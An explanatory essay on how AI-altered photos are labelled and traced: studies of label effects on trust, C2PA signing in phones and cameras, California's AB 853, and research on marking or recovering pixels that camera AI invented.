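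Photographers had some reason to fear AI labels. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a wire-service photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought even the real photograph was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of the outlet were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-generated, even when it was real. The study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. Labelling the AI images slightly reduced the penalty but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about a picture's origin.

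If phones marked every photo that a generative model had processed, and platforms turned each mark into a prominent label, Meta's problem would return on a larger scale. A useful label would have to state what changed, for example "distant text may be wrong" or "face reshaped".

### When a missing label looks like a guarantee

Labels also affect the pictures that don't have them. If some posts say "AI-generated", viewers may conclude that the others are real.

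Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how labels affect belief in news pictures on 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with pictures that AI had generated or altered, and judged whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI pictures were labelled, with "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Once people had seen a label, they rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher than people in the group without labels did.

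The second effect is small, but it applies to every picture without a label. Let $p$ be the share of AI pictures that a platform labels. Using these estimates, the average change in how authentic AI pictures seem is

$$\Delta = -0.091\,p + 0.019\,(1-p),$$

which is zero when $p \approx 0.17$. If the platform labelled fewer than about one AI picture in six, its labels would make AI pictures as a whole look slightly more real. This is a rough guide. For unlabelled AI pictures alone, the estimated increase was only 0.011 and not statistically significant, which would put the break-even point nearer one in nine. The effect might also weaken if people rarely saw a label.

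Larger experiments had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two surveys with 11,044 respondents in total. Labelling only some AI pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic to respondents. Labels also reduced their belief in posts whose claims were true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge true and false claims illustrated with either AI pictures or photographs. People correctly rejected false claims beside AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But labelling the AI pictures also made people more likely to believe false claims beside ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims beside the AI pictures. Overall, people became slightly worse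 at telling true claims from false ones, with d-prime falling from 0.47 to 0.41.

Trust in the labels was low. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% thought they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures. Even so, about three quarters of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

None of these studies tested a camera's default changes, and most of their AI pictures were far more misleading than a smoothed cheek. Under current rules, though, most altered phone photos will carry no visible label and will appear beside AI pictures that do. The results suggest that viewers may then trust an invented letter or a reshaped jaw a little more than if nothing were labelled. Adding more labels would reduce that risk but could extend suspicion to photographs with only trivial edits, so Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend looking for ways to certify authentic content as well.

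## Provenance: signed histories and recoverable originals

Labels on some AI pictures make unlabelled ones look slightly more trustworthy, which gives camera makers a reason to attach a provenance record to every photo. This is a verifiable record of where a picture came from and how people or software have changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main open standard for such records, Content Credentials. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that Google wants to sort pictures by whether they come with proof of how they were made, instead of sorting them into "AI" and "not AI".

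### How a camera signs a picture

The camera first runs the finished picture through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same number.

Next, the camera writes a list containing the hash, the device or app that made the picture, and how it did so, for example by capturing a scene or generating pixels with AI.

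The camera then signs the list with a private key $k$, which stays inside a protected chip. A matching public key $K$ is open to everyone:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(\text{list}), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_K(\text{list}, s) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

Only a device that holds $k$ can produce a signature $s$ that passes the check with $K$. A certification authority issues a certificate stating that $K$ belongs to an approved camera, app or publisher. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) compares this with the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine.

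Finally, the viewer's software calculates the hash of the picture it received and compares it with the one on the list. It also checks the signature and the certificate. If somebody changed an 8 to a B on a number plate after the camera signed the picture, the hashes don't match. If they also wrote the new hash into the list, the signature check fails. They can still delete the whole record, which leaves an ordinary unsigned picture.

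Honest edits, even a small crop, also break the match, so an editing program that supports the standard adds its changes to the history and signs the new version with its own key. Any of those edits could have replaced the entire picture, which means a careful viewer has to compare the final version with the original. Kherraz suggests that browsers could load both and let people switch between them with a double tap.

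### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that an approved device or program made the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture matches the scene. If the Xiaomi 17 Ultra had signed its eclipse photos, the signature on a photo showing craters on the Sun would have been valid, and viewers might have trusted the photo more because of it.

How much a signature proves about the scene depends on when the camera signs. If the image signal processor signs the finished JPEG, any detail that a neural network invented is already part of the signed original. Kherraz proposes a chip that signs the sensor's readings as soon as they are digitized, so that everything the processor does afterwards would count as an edit.

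This would be a much stronger guarantee, but someone has to store the readings. A 12-megapixel sensor that records 12 bits per pixel produces 18 megabytes per frame, so a burst of nine frames takes up 162 megabytes, while the finished photo takes up 2 to 4 megabytes. Kherraz also proposes a more practical version in which the image processor does the signing, but this could lose the main advantage, depending on where in the processor the signing happens.

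Saving a raw file doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images* that many phones build their raw file by merging a burst of shots. If the merging software uses generative AI, even the raw file may contain invented detail.

### Which cameras keep a record

Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every JPEG that their camera app saves, with a description suited to the capture mode. The credentials mark pictures taken with the generative zoom, so they record at least some of the AI processing inside the camera. They cover the picture as a whole, so a viewer can't tell from them whether the AI invented a particular roof tile or letter. Google Photos adds later edits to the record, whether or not they involved AI.

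Google has also made the Pixel's signature hard to forge. The private key never leaves a security chip. Before certifying a key, Google's servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started with an approved version of Android, and that a registered app made the request. The camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA had defined by September 2025. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the system still depends on the phone's software staying secure.

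Samsung took nearly the opposite approach with the Galaxy S25. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) reports that the phone added Content Credentials to pictures edited with AI tools but not to ordinary photos. An enhanced Moon picture would presumably carry no credentials, since its owner hadn't used an editing tool.

PetaPixel argues that marking only AI pictures gives dishonest people a reason to remove the mark. If every real photo carried a record, removing it would only make the picture look suspicious. This is a good argument for signing ordinary photos. But PetaPixel also writes that it is "very easy to prove a photo is real and unchanged", and those are different claims. A signature can show that a photo is unchanged since the camera saved it, but the saved photo may show letters that were never in the scene.

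Apple has built its own system, in which its servers develop signed sensor data from the iPhone 18 Pro's Reference mode into a reference image that nobody can alter. The Photos app shows this image alongside the ordinary picture. Cult of Mac reported before the launch that the system apparently wasn't based on C2PA. Mendes (2026), in *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro’s new Reference Image camera mode*, reports that Apple considers standards such as C2PA helpful but vulnerable to compromise.

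People can compare the reference image with the ordinary photo to see alterations, including any the phone made before saving the photo, though the reference image doesn't list them. If the ordinary photo has craters that the reference image lacks, the phone added them. The reference image starts from signed readings, but it is still a processed picture, because Apple's servers have to fill in colour and adjust the tone.

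The feature has large gaps. Owners have to turn it on before taking the photo, so it won't help someone who learns only later that a picture matters. It works with the main camera, but invented detail is most likely at long zoom. According to Apple, it wasn't available in China at launch, and people in the EU could view reference images but not capture them. Apple planned to add SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to most edited images later in 2026, but the watermark would record only edits made after capture.

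PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* lists Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon as makers of dedicated cameras that can sign pictures at capture. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes special firmware for Canon cameras that hashes the pixels together with the exposure data and signs the result. The firmware also adds the location and a time obtained from a server. Dedicated cameras have bigger sensors and real zoom lenses, so they have less need to invent detail. A signed picture from one of them is therefore probably better evidence of the scene than a signed phone picture taken at 100-times zoom.

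### When Nikon's camera signed the wrong picture

In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6III could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which lays one picture over another, accepted an unsigned file as one of the layers, and the camera put a valid signature on the result. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

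The camera's software signed more than it should have, so nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key. Generative zoom creates a similar problem when a phone signs the result as an ordinary photograph. The withdrawal also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong, because viewers could no longer rely on the certificates behind their pictures.

### What platforms do with the record

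A platform that resizes a photo creates a file with a different hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches even if the platform keeps the metadata. To preserve the history, the platform would have to add its own entry and sign the new copy, which is more complicated than discarding the history.

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and only in the description. Platforms have more reason to warn people about a fake video than about a holiday photo, so they were probably no better at showing viewers the credentials that cameras attach to photos.

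Support for the standard has grown since then, and in July 2026 C2PA announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Membership doesn't guarantee that a platform keeps provenance data, but anyone can check by uploading a signed photo, downloading the platform's copy and opening both in a verification tool.

### California's AB 853

California's AB 853, adopted in 2025, will require large platforms from 1 January 2027 to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data, tell users when it is available, and let them inspect it. The law will also bar platforms from knowingly stripping the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

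California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* requires camera makers to have their devices embed a hidden record in content by default. The record must include the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and when the device created or altered the content. The rule covers devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, and makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

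The law doesn't require a record of what the device altered. A future phone that added craters to photos of the Sun could comply by recording only its name and the time. That information would help an investigator who knew that this phone model added craters, but it wouldn't help most viewers.

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, from May 2025, which required makers to tell people about the provenance settings when they first used the camera. The camera also had to show a clear indicator while it was adding provenance data. The final section on devices includes neither requirement. Both were about the record, not the alteration, so they wouldn't have warned anyone about craters, but the first-use notice would have told owners that a record existed.

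Another part of California's law could fill the gap. It already requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the images those systems create. It is unclear whether a diffusion model inside a phone's camera counts as such a system.

Industry groups opposed AB 853. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the Consumer Technology Association's complaint that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". TechNet's *Floor Alert*, written for a coalition of opponents in September 2025, argues that a fixed mandate could undermine standards that groups such as C2PA are still developing. It also calls the rules impractical for cameras sold to businesses and predicts higher costs "with little demonstrated benefit".

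The worry about tools is now much weaker for phones, because the Pixel 10 was already signing every JPEG when TechNet wrote, and the final law doesn't require what isn't feasible. The point about business cameras is stronger, because a factory that photographs its own parts and never publishes the pictures gains little from a mandatory signature. The doubt about benefits is also reasonable, because a record helps only if people look at it, and this one leaves out the information that would expose silent alteration.

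Some of the bill's supporters seem to have overlooked that omission. Consumer Reports praised AB 853 for putting provenance markings on "authentic, human-generated content", by which it meant whatever a recording device captures. It is less safe to assume that captured content is authentic now that cameras can generate letters that weren't in the scene.

### A mask of invented pixels

Researchers at Samsung have proposed two kinds of record that would show what the camera changed. The simpler one, from Punnappurath and colleagues, is a mask that marks each pixel as authentic or possibly invented. A viewer could lay the mask over the photo and see, for example, that the third character of a number plate might be invented.

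The researchers describe different methods for networks that the camera's engineers can't modify and for those that they can retrain. With a network they can't modify, the phone has only the input $x$ and the output $y$. It fits a smooth formula $f$ that turns the input colours into the output colours as closely as possible, then flags the pixels where the formula is far off:

$$M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y_i - f(x_i)| > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

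Here $M_i$ is the mask at pixel $i$ and $t$ is a threshold. In an overexposed sky where every pixel is equally white, a formula applied to the whole picture gives every pixel the same new colour. When Punnappurath and colleagues tried an exposure-correction network on such a sky, it added clouds, which the mask flagged because they differed from the formula's flat sky. This kind of formula also can't remove noise or sharpen edges, so a low threshold would flag legitimate noise removal and sharpening too.

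If engineers can retrain the network, they can make it separate the two kinds of detail. They first train it only for accuracy, then train a copy further for realism. The phone runs both versions, and the mask marks where their outputs differ by more than a threshold. Alternatively, a second network can add the realistic detail to the first one's output, so everything the second network adds is suspect. In a test with the upscaling network Real-ESRGAN, the extra training changed a Korean character and made the digits 9 and 6 look like 0, and the mask highlighted the errors.

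A camera may run several such networks in a row, in which case the mask combines the flagged pixels from every step. A larger version can also record which step flagged each pixel. For a 12-megapixel photo, a full-resolution mask takes up about 150 to 300 kilobytes after compression. A half-resolution mask takes up 64 to 96 kilobytes, or 2 to 3% of an ordinary photo file.

This would be far more informative than a note saying "AI was used". But no single threshold works for both leaves and letters. Punnappurath and colleagues illustrate the mask with a handful of pictures and give no figures for how often it misses invented detail or flags real detail. A viewer who learns that a character is suspect also still can't see what the camera had before the AI processing.

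### Recovering the picture before the generative step

Masud and colleagues address that last problem in the April 2026 paper that showed AI zoom altering a number plate. They want the owner of a finished photo to be able to recover the image that went into the generative step.

Their method relies on the phone briefly having both images, the earlier one $x$ and the finished one $y$. While it does, the phone trains a very small network to calculate one from the other:

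$$\hat{x}_{uv} = y_{uv} - \Theta\big(u,\, v,\, \Phi(y)_{uv}\big)$$

An encoder, $\Phi$, describes each pixel of the finished photo and its surroundings with 64 numbers. A decoder, $\Theta$, takes those numbers and the pixel's position $(u,v)$ and estimates how much the generative step changed the pixel. Subtracting this estimate from the finished pixel gives the recovered pixel $\hat{x}_{uv}$.

The makers train the encoder and decoder in advance on many pairs of images. When someone takes a photo, the phone keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts the decoder 1,000 times to fit that picture. It then saves both in the photo's metadata, where they take up 180 kilobytes (127 for the encoder and 53 for the decoder). Anyone with the file can run the calculation later without the phone. The training rewards only accuracy, so it does not encourage the network to add realistic detail of its own.

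The researchers score their results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the typical error with the full brightness range and is measured in decibels. For pictures with 256 brightness levels,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{e},$$

where $e$ is the root mean square error. Higher scores are better. A gain of 6 decibels roughly halves the error, and a gain of 20 divides it by ten. The table compares the method with a much larger network, 64 megabytes in size, that had to work from the finished photo alone. The errors in brackets follow from the formula.

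| Type of picture (dataset) | With 180 KB of metadata | Without per-image metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged photographs (DIV2K) | 32.96 dB (5.7 levels) | 32.25 dB (6.2 levels) |
| Enlarged text (MARCONet) | 31.26 dB (7.0 levels) | 27.22 dB (11.1 levels) |
| Brightened dark scenes (LOL) | 36.34 dB (3.9 levels) | 23.04 dB (18.0 levels) |

The metadata hardly matters for ordinary photographs but makes a large difference for text and dark scenes, where many different originals can lead to the same finished image. A text enhancer turns slightly blurred and very blurred words into the same crisp letters, so the large network can't recover how blurred they were. It also can't recover how dark a brightened scene used to be, so part of its 18-level error is probably just the wrong overall brightness.

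The method also uses space well compared with saving the difference between the two images as a compressed JPEG. On 12-megapixel pictures, a 181-kilobyte difference file gave 27.44 decibels and a 416-kilobyte file gave 34.67, while the method's network gave 35.12.

These scores don't show whether a recovered letter is the right one. Meding and Sorge added a pistol to a photo, which changed it by 1.83 levels, equivalent to a score of about 43 decibels. That is better than any score in the table, so a recovered image could score well and still be wrong about something as important as a pistol. The result for dark scenes is also less impressive than it looks, because a dark photo may use only the lowest 50 levels, and brightening it fivefold to make it readable would turn an error of 3.9 levels into about 19.

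The examples are more encouraging. An enhancer had turned the word "mail" in distant, sign-like text into "mall", and the method restored the "i". It also recovered "GQB" from "608" on a number plate. But Masud and colleagues chose the plate by hand. A fairer test would count how many characters people can read correctly in hundreds of recovered pictures.

The method faces several other obstacles to use on phones. Adjusting the decoder took about three seconds on a powerful desktop graphics processor, and the researchers didn't test the method on a phone or on images from inside a commercial camera. It also works best with a separate encoder for each type of enhancement, and using one shared encoder lowered the scores by up to 1.5 decibels. Finally, it recovers the image as it was just before the generative step, so anything an earlier step invented would remain.

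A phone could instead save a second complete photo, as the Pixel does above 30 times zoom. That copy is much more accurate than a recovered one, but it adds megabytes instead of 180 kilobytes, and the owner can forward one photo without the other. Metadata, by contrast, stays in the photo's file unless a platform strips it.

Neither Samsung proposal protects against tampering. Someone who replaced the saved network could make the "recovered" image show almost anything. Content Credentials could prevent this if the camera included a hash of the mask or network in the list it signs. The file would then show both where it came from and what the image looked like before the generative step. A phone maker might also use the signed list for the mark that EU law requires on some AI output.

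### Privacy

A signature can identify the person behind a photo. If a camera signs everything with the same key, anyone can match a photo posted anonymously to one posted under the photographer's name. Kherraz warns that this could endanger journalists. Giving many cameras the same key would hide the individual, but a thief who extracted it could sign fakes that appear to come from any of them. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of keys to pick from at random.

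Google goes further and uses each key for only one photo. Its servers check that the phone is genuine without learning who owns it. This protects photographers' privacy well, but if someone hacks a Pixel, Google may be unable to tell which earlier photos came from it. Apple seems to have chosen differently. 9to5Mac reported from a test version that Apple may revoke a compromised sensor's earlier authentications, which would require some way of linking them to the sensor. Apple doesn't receive the raw photo itself, according to PhotoWorkout's reading of the same test version.

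The rest of the record can also reveal too much. A signed time and location would help expose an old war photo presented as new, but could also show where a source lives. C2PA lets people remove such details from the record. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines this removal and treats the metadata as a new source of data that others can store and use.

Recoverable originals create a privacy risk. If a phone smoothed a face and saved the data needed to undo the edit, everyone who received the portrait could see the acne it had hidden. A sensible design would let the owner remove that data before sharing and would record the removal, so that an insurer, for example, would know to ask for the full file.

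### Photographs of screens

Someone can also get a valid signature for a fake picture without hacking anything, by displaying it on a good monitor and photographing the screen. The signature is correct because the camera did capture the light from the screen. The Reddit user who tested Samsung's Moon enhancer photographed a blurred Moon on a monitor, and a camera that signed every photo would have signed those photos too.

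Sony tries to prevent this by recording depth. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes how Sony cameras save three-dimensional data with the signature when the photographer presses the shutter. A monitor is flat, while people in a real crowd stand at many distances from the camera, so the depth data should expose a photograph of a screen.

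Depth data can't help much when the real subject is as flat as a picture of it, such as a contract, a cracked wall or a number plate. Very distant subjects are also difficult, because cameras generally measure depth from small differences between viewpoints, and at long range these differences become too small to detect. The real Moon and a picture of the Moon on a faraway billboard would both register as distant. Depth data also can't show whether the camera invented the texture on a face that really was three-dimensional.

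### Live views that leave no file

A video call or a headset normally leaves no file to sign, but a signed record is still possible. The phone that adjusts a caller's eyes could send a signed note saying so with the video, and the other person's phone could display the note during the call. This would require only a few bytes of data and the cooperation of the companies that make the apps.

Sending the data needed to recover the original face would be much harder. If the phone attached 180 kilobytes to each of 30 frames a second, the recovery data would require 43 megabits per second, many times what a video call normally uses. At three seconds of adjustment per picture, the process would also be about 90 times too slow. A practical version would have to share one network across many frames or send the unaltered video as a second stream.

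A headset has both the camera images and the view it displays, so it could keep the last half-minute of each and save them if the wearer asked. A wearer who tripped over a step that the display had covered could then examine both recordings. But the headset would constantly record everyone nearby, including people who never agreed to it, even if it erased most of the footage seconds later.
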